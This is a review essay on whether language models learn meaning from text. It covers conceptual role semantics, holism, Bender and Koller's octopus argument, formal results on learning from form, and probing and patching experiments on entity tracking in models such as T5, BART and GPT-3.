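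Inferential role differs from distribution, although the two overlap. When Grindrod and colleagues trained Word2vec on a sample of Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "can" were "could", "must" and "will". These words occur in similar places, but "You must leave" has very different consequences from "You can leave". A language model that continues both sentences appropriately has learned more than which words resemble each other.

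### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) makes the best-known case for applying conceptual role semantics to language models. It responds to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.

Their first premise is that reference does not determine meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning. Even an ordinary term like "postage stamp" is not tied to a known set of objects. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of pheromones if intelligent ants used it. People recognise these as stamps without having considered all such cases in advance.

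These examples count against identifying a word's meaning with the things it actually refers to. They count much less against the theory of intensions, on which "King of San Francisco" picks out someone in other possible worlds. They also don't show that meaning could exist without any reference, because one can understand "aphid-sized accordion" by combining "aphid" and "accordion", which both refer to real things.

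The second premise is that conceptual roles explain what reference can't. Roughly, something is a postage stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The concept therefore depends on those of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. In another example, which Piantadosi and Hill borrow from Block, most people cannot explain what force and mass are, but *f* = *ma* is meaningful to them because they know how the quantities are related. This is plausible, though people also push objects and weigh them, so the role "force" plays for them is not purely verbal.

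If meaning depends on roles, then one must examine how a system's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has meanings. Piantadosi and Hill therefore reject arguments that language models cannot have meanings because they only learn to predict words. One cannot tell from the training objective what internal organisation the network developed to meet it.

Piantadosi and Hill next argue that a network could learn conceptual roles from text, because human conceptual roles helped to produce the text. Scientists can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused those movements. Mathematical results called embedding theorems also show that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a series of one-dimensional measurements. Text might similarly preserve much of the structure of thought. Piantadosi and Hill recognise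 that the theorems show only that an impoverished record can contain more than it seems to. The comparison with gravity is also limited, because astronomers already know that their measurements are of the moon, whereas a network has to discover the structure without being told what the structure is about.

The last premise is empirical. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that similarities among language models' internal states resemble human judgements of similarity, and that the models can extend stories, answer questions and solve reasoning problems, which requires using concepts together in the right way. They conclude that language models probably already have some aspects of human meaning.

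They treat reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they expect that perception and action would give a system a richer understanding. They compare this to people learning that water is H₂O. The word "water" was meaningful before this discovery, which added to its role.

The argument is a persuasive reply to the view that a word without a referent is meaningless. Its positive conclusion depends on accepting conceptual role semantics, as Piantadosi and Hill say. The argument also establishes less for "chest" than for "justice". If reference is part of the role of "chest", a network without reference has at most part of the word's meaning, and it is still an open question whether the missing part is an enrichment, like knowing the chemistry of water, or something more basic.

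### An inferentialist reading of language models

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply Brandom's version of the theory. They prefer it to distributional semantics, which they think explains little about what meaning is or how modern networks behave. Because Brandom explains mental content through linguistic norms, they think they can apply his theory to language models without deciding whether the models have minds or intentions.

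They reject truth-conditional semantics for language models because truth for such a system is relative to its training data. If meaning were truth conditions, they argue, the models would produce language without meaning, which seems counterintuitive. This argument won't convince an opponent, because the dispute is about whether the models' language has meaning. An opponent could also say that the models' sentences have truth conditions simply because they are in English.

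Arai and Tsugawa see a source of normativity in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many language models undergo after learning to predict text. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for language models is a kind of consensus. Feedback does apply human standards to the model's answers, but people can prefer a false answer to a true one, and a model adjusted to their preferences has not obviously taken on a commitment that others can hold it to. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way the networks process language.

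### If every connection counts

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that conceptual role semantics leads to holism, the view that the meaning of every word depends on the meanings of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates this with a chain of inferential links from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". If all such links contribute to meaning, then changing the meaning of one word changes the meanings of the rest.

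No two people make exactly the same inferences, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word. Two people could not strictly disagree about whether dogs make good pets, because "dogs" and "pets" would mean something different to each of them. One person could not change their mind about it either, because the words would have new meanings after the change.

One response is to let only some inferences determine a word's meaning. Perhaps the meaning of "squirrel" depends on "animal" but not on "Australia". This requires a principled distinction between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and those that express beliefs about the world, and Quine argued that there is no such distinction. Brandom's appeal to norms helps in another way, because people make different inferences about gold but *should* all make the same ones about its atomic number.

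The most common reply is that communication requires only similar meanings, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore objected that this presupposes what it should explain. A holist cannot give the natural explanation of why two people have similar concepts of cats, which is that they both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. On the holist's view, they don't share these beliefs, because they don't mean exactly the same thing by "mammal" or "pet" either.

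Grindrod and colleagues answer by comparing a word's nearest neighbours in two sets of word vectors, so they don't need to assume that the neighbours have identical meanings. To see how stable the neighbours are, they first counted words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, and its closest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". "Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. All its similarity scores shifted slightly, but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order.

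They repeated the test on a larger scale with Word2vec, adding the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to 143 million words of Wikipedia. "Atomism", which is rare in the Wikipedia sample, lost "structuralist" and "Hegelian" from its ten closest neighbours and gained "Stoics" and "metaphysics". "Can" kept the same ten neighbours, though the last two changed places.

This is good evidence that a holistic system need not be chaotic, since a change to one word can affect all the others without affecting them noticeably. It is less direct evidence about communication, because the two sets of vectors in each test shared most of their text, and two people's experiences may overlap much less. The comparison also relies on spelling. The researchers can tell that "understand" is a neighbour of "know" in both sets because the words are spelled the same way in each. This works for speakers of one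 language, but not for comparing a person's thoughts with a network's hidden states, which have no common spelling. In such cases the items have to be paired in some other way, such as by matching the overall pattern of similarities.

Small differences in meaning may sometimes matter, and Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication comes in degrees. A guest who says yes to peas but dislikes the marrowfat peas they are served has discovered a difference in meaning that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

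### Connecting roles with reference

A theory of roles may explain how two people can understand each other, but not what they are talking about. Fodor compared one computational version of conceptual role semantics to the claim that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library. Someone who followed the instructions would find only more words, not Napoleon. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which two people's words have the same role in their heads but refer to different liquids, supports a similar objection.

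Many defenders of conceptual role semantics reply that meaning has two factors. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls them narrow and wide meaning and illustrates them with the sentence "I am in danger of being run over." When two people say this, the narrow meaning is the same, which explains why both leap out of the way. The wide meaning differs because each refers to a different person. If Block says "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", the wide meaning is the same as when he says "I am in danger of being run over", but the narrow meaning differs, since he might not leap if he had forgotten his name.

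The second factor also helps with holism. Because their word "dog" refers to the same animals, two people can disagree about dogs even if the word has a somewhat different role for each of them. One can then call the two roles similar when most of the two people's beliefs about dogs have the same truth conditions.

Fodor and Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who accepts that sentences have both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they count both as meaning. His reply is fair but doesn't answer the question. If nothing about a role restricts what a word with that role can refer to, learning the role of "water" perfectly would not give a network any reference to water.

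Harman avoids the problem of joining two factors by having only one. For him, the role of "water" extends into the world and includes seeing and drinking water. Block calls such roles "long-arm", as opposed to "short-arm" roles, which stop at the body's surface. The choice matters greatly for a text-only language model, because its short-arm roles might closely resemble human ones, but its long-arm roles would not unless the people who wrote the text count as part of its connection to the world.

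The philosopher Diego Marconi draws a related distinction between two abilities. Inferential competence lets someone draw conclusions, recognise synonyms and know that a manatee is a mammal. Referential competence lets someone apply words to things, as when they call a horse "horse" or say whether there are spoons in the drawer. The encyclopedia's article on word meaning gives the example of a bookish zoologist who knows far more facts about manatees than a person who has lived among them, but may be worse at recognising one.

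Neuropsychology provides some evidence that these abilities are separate. Some patients lose much of their referential competence but keep their inferential competence, while others show the opposite pattern. The review *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence* reports that recent neuroscience suggests two partly different brain systems may support the two abilities.

Marconi's distinction describes what language models can do more precisely than a simple verdict on whether they understand. Drawing correct conclusions from a story is evidence of inferential competence. A text-only language model can't look in the drawer for spoons, though one that also takes images as input can attempt such tasks. The distinction doesn't settle what the model's words refer to, because competence is not the same as reference. People who couldn't pick out a manatee can still talk about manatees,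 partly by relying on others who can. The patients are also an imperfect precedent, because they learned their words while they could see and name things. Their cases show that inferential competence can survive the loss of referential competence, but leave open whether it could develop in a system that never had referential competence.

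## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A text-only language model is trained on sentences about keys and chests but has no access to the objects themselves. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no amount of text can teach such a model meaning. Later mathematical work supports a more mixed answer. Under idealised conditions, a model can learn from text which expressions mean the same thing and which sentences follow from which, but not what any of them are about.

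### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Let E be the set of a language's expressions and I the set of communicative intents, which are people's purposes in using them, such as giving information or asking for something. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I

On this account, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. To understand *e* is to retrieve *i*. One expression can belong to several pairs. For example, someone might say "The chest is empty" to report a fact or to accuse the listener of taking the key.

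Another relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays the same in every use. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener infers the intent from that meaning and the situation. If someone says that a photographer asked them "to do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that this means posing with a hand inside one's coat. Bender and Koller leave open what conventional meanings are, but require that they have an interpretation, such as a way to test sentences for truth. C therefore connects language with something outside it, as M does.

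The argument is then:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. A learner cannot find out how two sets are paired if it only observes members of one of them.
4. So a language model cannot learn M or C from its training data.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

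The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. This may satisfy A, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus cannot help, because it would have to connect words with things. The story is a version of Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything but more symbols.

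### Objections

Defining meaning by intents sets a high standard. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an expression's standing meaning from what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A person can know what "The chest is empty" means without knowing whether it is an accusation, so a network that failed to learn M might still learn C. Bender and Koller deny this too, because C also connects expressions to things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related reply using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense, the way it presents that referent. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in sense, and a network's representations might carry sense without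 reference. But Frege thought that sense determines reference, so a network with the full sense of "coconut" would already have something that singles out coconuts.

Although the training data contain only expressions, some expressions reveal a lot about others. Bender and Koller imagine a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They argue that the model cannot learn to run a program because it never sees a program's inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller replied that a learner can use such tests only if its developer equips it to recognise and interpret them, which goes beyond form. This reply seems too quick, because the tests also create patterns in the text. Programmers who write "x = 3" tend to follow it with "assert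 x == 3" and not "assert x == 4", and a network could pick up that pattern by learning to predict code.

The main objection concerns the step from one-sided data to the conclusion. People write texts because they have intents, so the texts carry information about those intents. Let p(*i*) be the probability that a speaker has the intent *i*, and p(*e* | *i*) the probability that they then use *e*. The probability of *e* in a text is

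p(*e*) = Σᵢ p(*i*) p(*e* | *i*)

A learner that sees only text can estimate the left side. Many combinations on the right give the same total, so Bender and Koller are right that text alone does not determine M. But text does rule out the combinations that give a different total, and a learner that can assume something about how people choose their words can rule out many more. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that linguistic form is not empty, because it preserves people's practices of referring to things.

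It is harder to say how much of this information concerns the world. Williams considers the suggestion that a network's states correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts near the speaker. But people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional.

Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has not held up. They reasoned that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered their description of the bear emergency with "You're not going to get away with this!", but current language models give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that language models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they need another way to guess what comes next. Good advice removes one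 reason to believe the argument's conclusion but does not refute it, because Bender and Koller can still say that the reader supplies the meaning.

### Learning from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the example of unit tests into a mathematical question. They imagine a learner that can make assertion queries, each of which asks whether two expressions have the same value in a given context (the text to the left and right of the expression). The learner can query any expressions and always gets a true answer. Real text provides much less information, so what this learner can learn is an upper limit on what a system could learn from the assertions in it.

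The learner has to compute a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which cannot make queries, then receives two representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If it is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning.

Emulation is possible for every strongly transparent language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value in all contexts where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since "2+6" is 8 wherever it appears. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as the expression. The representation is the position of the first match. The first match for both "2+6" and "3+5" is "8", so they get the same representation. "2+5" gets a different one because its first match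 is "7". The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the expression itself.

This is a real but narrow achievement. The learner can tell that "2+6" equals "3+5" without any concept of quantity. Its representation is only a position in a list of strings, and the method would work just as well if the strings stood for something other than numbers.

The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs check whether a number *n* is less than a number *m*. Each program specifies *n*, but *m* is a hidden constant of the language and may be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent the expression "leq()", which is true when *n* is less than *m*, and the expression "True". Suppose it asks whether the two are equal when *n* is 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is always yes. If *m* is infinite, they are equal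 in every program. If *m* is 1,001, they differ when *n* is 1,001 or more. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it computes the same representations, and comparing them must give the wrong result in one case. More queries don't solve the problem, because *m* could still be a finite number larger than every *n* tested.

Merrill and colleagues take this to suggest a fundamental limit on what language models can understand from text. The proof is correct, but it sets an extreme standard, because the learner fails if it makes even one mistake across infinitely many contexts. If *n* never exceeds a million, 20 well-chosen queries are enough to find *m*. The difficulty is also not specific to text, since someone who ran the programs and saw their outputs, but could not look up *m*, would be in the same position as the learner.

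English is not strongly transparent either. "It" refers to different things in different contexts, and Wu, Merrill and colleagues prove in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) that referential opacity also violates the condition, as in "Ann believes that the morning star is a planet", which may become false if one replaces "morning star" with "evening star". They add that strong transparency may not be necessary for emulation, so the theorems leave the case of English open.

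A text collection with many authors creates another problem. Merrill and colleagues prove that if assertions reveal only that *some* author treats two sentences as equivalent in a context, even an unlimited number of assertions can leave open whether the sentences have the same value. Real text contains more information because it also shows how often authors treat the sentences as equivalent.

### Entailment from sentence probabilities

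People seldom state that two sentences are equivalent, but what they choose to say next may also reveal something about meaning. After "I have two cats", a speaker might continue with "One is orange", but would hardly say "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses this pattern to recover entailment from the probabilities of an ideal language model, which assigns each text exactly the probability that speakers will produce it.

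They assume that speakers follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. After saying *x*, such a speaker continues with *y* with a probability proportional to

exp(information that *y* adds to *x* − cost of *y*)

where longer sentences cost more. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds no information. Ending the text, which they write as $, adds none either. So the probability of continuing with *y*, divided by the probability of stopping, depends only on the two costs. The same is true of a speaker who has just said *y* and might say it again. Therefore, if *x* entails *y*,

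p(*xy*) / p(*x*$) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*$)

Here p(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and p(*x*$) is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. The equation means that *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. The test score is the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right side. A score of zero indicates entailment, and a positive score indicates that *y* adds information.

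For an example with invented probabilities, let *x* be "There is an old key in the chest" and *y* be "There is a key in the chest". If p(*xy*) = 0.00002 and p(*x*$) = 0.002, the left side is 0.01. If p(*yy*) = 0.00004 and p(*y*$) = 0.004, the right side is also 0.01, so the score is zero. The table adds two more pairs, also with invented figures:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Left side | Right side | Score |
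|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an old key in the chest | There is a key in the chest | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| There is a key in the chest | There is an old key in the chest | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| There is an old key in the chest | There is an apple in the chest | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3.4 |

The test correctly distinguishes the first two rows. An old key is a key, but a key need not be old, so calling a key old adds information.

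A zero score does not quite guarantee entailment, because the score can also be zero when *y* nearly contradicts *x*, as Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen noted in a later correction. The formula averages over speakers with different beliefs. Most of them would never say *y* after *x*, but the few who would say it convey a lot of information, and the two effects can cancel out.

Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would also be impractical, since most long sentences occur rarely or never. The researchers estimate that the test would need about 10 billion training sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly as many as were in the training data of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For ten-word sentences, it would need ten million times as many. A neural network can generalise to sentences it has not seen, but training does little to improve its estimate of p(*yy*), because people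 rarely say the same sentence twice in a row. The test did work better than chance on texts from simulated Gricean speakers, in an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances.

Another of their theorems does not depend on Grice. Suppose that whenever two languages differ in which sentences entail which, some text is more probable in one than in the other. Then the probabilities of texts determine the entailments, and the same holds for other semantic relations. However, the proof gives no method for working out the entailments from the probabilities, and there may be no computable method.

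### Redundancy in real text

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment. On four general datasets, the scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, but entailed pairs tended to have higher scores, the opposite of what was predicted. It was as if people preferred to continue with something they had already implied. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversal more clearly. Some special datasets, notably one about "and" and "or", followed the original prediction, while others, such as one about "all" and "some", showed the reversal.

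Real writers are more redundant than Gricean speakers. The researchers took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. After they checked by hand, the rate of such cases ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news articles. They calculate that it would be well under 0.01% if writers always avoided redundancy. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions. One reviewer complained of a lemon in their beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer listed the faults of some oysters and then expressed disappointment in them.

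Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. If people repeat themselves in case a listener misses something, a version of the test that states the first sentence several times should have restored the predicted direction, but it did not. Merrill and colleagues suggest instead that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so speakers are more willing to state it afterward. This does not yet account for "and" and "or". They also acknowledge that the language models may estimate some of the probabilities badly.

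The experiment is good evidence that the probabilities are sensitive to entailment or something closely related, but weaker evidence that entailment can be learned in the way the proof describes. The researchers needed labelled pairs to learn which direction of the test indicated entailment, and the direction predicted by the theory was wrong for most of the datasets. They compared the test with a baseline based on sentence length, but an entailed sentence also tends to share words with the sentence before it, which may make it more probable regardless of its meaning.

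### What entailments leave out

Even a network that recovered every entailment would have only relations between sentences. For an inferentialist, those relations would be a large part of meaning. In model-theoretic semantics, a full list of entailments shows which sets of situations contain which others, but does not identify the situations. The entailments would establish that "There is an old key in the chest" is true only when "There is a key in the chest" is true, but not what distinguishes a key from an apple. The same entailments fit more than one assignment of words to things, as with the languages in which "cat" and "mouse" have swapped meanings.

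The disagreement with Bender and Koller is partly about what to call this. They accept that a network might learn a kind of "deep syntax" from form, along with a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Søgaard follows Marconi in separating inferential from referential semantics, and suspects that people who deny that language models have any semantics mean only that the models lack the referential kind. He thinks the models have both, but he bases this on the structure of their internal representations and their links with people, not on entailment.

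*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) concludes that systems trained on linguistic form without its context learn "provably impoverished representations" of communicative intent. For example, suppose people say "It's old" equally often about a key and about a chest in front of them, and nothing else in the text indicates which they mean. One bit of uncertainty about the intent then remains, and more text of the same kind will not remove it, although seeing the scene would.

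A person reading the transcript would face the same uncertainty. But English speakers who read "It's old" without seeing the scene know what the sentence means. Missing context therefore limits how well anyone can recover particular intents from text, but it does not show that a network can learn nothing about M or C.

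## Decoding described situations from hidden states

The experiments on entailment used only a language model's output, the probabilities it assigns to texts. Hidden states may reveal more about what the network has learned. Li and colleagues were the first to use dynamic semantics in detail to interpret hidden states. They tested whether a network that processes a story represents an information state, the set of situations compatible with the text so far.

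### Reading facts from T5 and BART

"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied two language models, T5 and BART. Each has an encoder that computes hidden states for the input text and a decoder that uses them to write a continuation. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so an early word's hidden state can carry information from later sentences.

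The texts were of two kinds, Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix them. Andreas points out that nobody asks for an empty beaker to be drained, so tracking the contents helps a network predict the next instruction. The text determines what every beaker holds, so its information state contains just one situation. TextWorld texts are transcripts of adventure games in which the player may not have seen every room, so some propositions remain unknown. To label these, the researchers trained a separate network to estimate what a reader could work out from the transcript.

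They fine-tuned T5 and BART to continue such texts, froze the encoders, and trained a probe with three parts:

- The *proposition embedder* turns a proposition into a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 red". It runs the sentence through the same encoder and averages the hidden states into one vector.
- The *localizer* picks out the hidden states that might carry the fact and averages them. In Alchemy, these belong to the words that describe the beaker at the start of the text. In TextWorld, they belong to every mention of the objects concerned.
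- The *classifier* compares the two vectors. In Alchemy, it applies a learned linear transformation to the localizer's vector and takes the dot product with the vector for each possible content of the beaker. The highest score wins. If the transformed vector is (1, 2), and the vectors for "1 green" and "empty" are (3, 0) and (0, 2), the scores are 3 and 4, so the probe outputs "empty". In TextWorld, it scores each proposition as true, false or unknown.

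An entity counts as correct only if the probe gets every proposition about it right, and a whole state counts as correct only if the probe gets every proposition in it right.

| | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
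| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The trained networks beat every baseline, but for single beakers T5 is only about 13 points better than guessing that nothing changed. T5 gets whole Alchemy states right 14.3% of the time, which is about how often seven independent guesses would all be right if each had a 75.5% chance (0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14).

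Most of the advantage came from general pretraining. Without fine-tuning, T5 still scored 74.1% on beakers and 94.3% on TextWorld entities. The best network with fine-tuning but no pretraining scored 62.8% and 81.2%.

As a kind of control, Li and colleagues also trained probes to recover facts about one entity from the words for another. In Alchemy, probes given the wrong beaker's words scored little better than guessing the most common state, which gets 32.4%. In TextWorld, probes given the wrong object's words scored 93.2%, against 94.6% with the right ones. Facts about a beaker therefore seem to be stored with that beaker's words, whereas facts about a game are spread widely through the transcript.

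### Splicing two situations together

To test whether the networks use this information, Li and colleagues wrote two texts that start with the same beakers. The first ends with beaker 1 being drained, and the second with beaker 2 being drained. They took the encoder's hidden states for the first text and replaced the states for the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding states from the second, creating a combination that no single text had produced. If the hidden states represent what the beakers contain, the decoder should now generate text consistent with both being empty, without instructions to drain, pour from or mix either.

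After the splice, 75.4% of T5's outputs were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% for the first text's unspliced hidden states and 29.1% for the second's. For BART, the figure was 57.7% after the splice, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% for the unspliced states. These texts used computer-generated instructions so that a program could check the outputs.

This is good evidence that the hidden states affect the output systematically. But the splice would have the same effect if the hidden states recorded only that someone had drained the beaker and the decoder had learned not to follow "drain" with another instruction for the same beaker.

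*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar swap on sentences where no single word is enough to tell who a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. Exchanging hidden states between the two sentences shifted the network's choice of name, while exchanging them between sentences with synonyms had no significant effect. The network studied most closely, a version of ALBERT, got both sentences right in only 31.5% of pairs, compared with 94.1% for people.

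### Trivial cases and harder tests

Kim and Schuster (2023) argued in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* that most of the Alchemy result has a simpler explanation. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's final contents matched its initial contents. In many others the beaker ended up empty, which a probe can often predict from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without any information about what was in it. These two kinds of case made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right in 86.8% of them, but in only 3.1% of the rest.

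A network could therefore do well on Alchemy by recording which words the text attached to which beaker, much as Andreas later conceded in his lecture. The error analysis by Li and colleagues also suggests this, since their BART probe was wrong about 44.6% of changed beakers and 13.3% of unchanged ones. But the linear probe may have missed some information. When they trained a BART decoder to read the hidden states, it recovered 53.5% of Alchemy states, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder that powerful can do some of the tracking itself, though the same test with a randomly initialised network gave 0%.

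Kim and Schuster designed a harder test, which examines a language model's answers instead of its hidden states. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". No operation empties a box outright, so the model cannot get the answer from a single instruction.

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained mainly on text, mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. A version of GPT-3.5 was right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. All the GPT-3.5 versions that did better than GPT-3 had also trained on code, where keeping track of variables matters. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found a similar benefit from code training in open language models. The much smaller T5 became nearly perfect after fine-tuning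 on the task. When its training examples had at most two operations, it got more than 45% of longer sequences right.

The boxes task may be harder than ordinary reading. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) compared language models with 48 people on short stories in which characters move objects. People chose the right location 79.3% of the time, and did worse when a story had more objects and moves. A language model with 410 million parameters matched them, and two with about 70 billion were almost always right. The results were similar when invented words replaced the objects' names, so the models were not just guessing where such objects usually are.

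Together, the two studies suggest that early language models could follow simple stories but not long lists of operations. However, Drożdż and Heilbron asked where an object ended up, which depends mainly on its last move, while the other study asked what a box contained, which depends on everything that happened to the box.

### Changing what the instructions mean

Even if hidden states record only the words, a probe might learn from its training labels how to interpret those words. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) introduces a test for this.

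Researchers trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 short programs that control a robot on a grid. The five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left, turn it right, put down a marker or pick one up. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grid the program produced from each, but never the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

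As the network generated a program, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict the direction the robot would be facing at that point in the program, its position, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. They scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

They then changed the meanings of the instructions, worked out what the same programs would do under the new meanings, and trained new probes to recover the new situations from the original hidden states. The "flip" version swapped left and right turns. The "adversarial" version changed all five instructions so that, for example, "turnRight" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. If the hidden states only listed the instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

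| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

An ordinary control task could not have tested this, because random labels leave no alternative rules for a probe to learn.

Scores were lower for the new meanings in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents the original ones. But a two-layer probe did almost as well on the flipped meanings, so much of its score could come from the probe interpreting the instructions itself. The adversarial comparison is also uneven. Markers affect none of the three features, and only two of the five original instructions turn the robot, compared with four of the adversarial ones. This makes the robot's direction harder to work out under the adversarial meanings, whatever the hidden states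 contain.

Flip is a fairer test because it produces a mirror image of the original path, at least when there are no obstacles. Even here, the text includes the grids that result from the original meanings, which might help the original probe. The best evidence may be that the linear probe's advantage on the original meanings over the flipped ones grew during training as the network became better at writing programs.

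The experiment also weakens Bender and Koller's reply that a learner can use unit tests only if a developer has equipped it to interpret them. This network learned to write programs that produced the required grids, although nobody had equipped it to interpret unit tests.

### How networks track changes

In dynamic semantics, a listener updates their representation of a situation after each event. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of such step-by-step updating in networks that they trained to follow 100 successive rearrangements of three or five objects.

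Some of the networks appeared to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For four rearrangements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, they would compute *ab* and *cd*, then (*ab*)(*cd*). Each round doubles the number of rearrangements combined, so seven rounds are enough for 100. Other networks first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and found the rest of the answer by a similar pairing method. Networks that used only pairing generally performed better on longer sequences. The evidence came from both probes and patching, but it does not show whether language models process stories in this way.

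An intermediate result such as *ab* specifies how any starting arrangement of the objects would change, not how they are actually arranged. Dynamic semantics treats the meaning of a sentence in the same way, as a function from one information state to another. A probe that decodes only situations could miss this kind of intermediate result.

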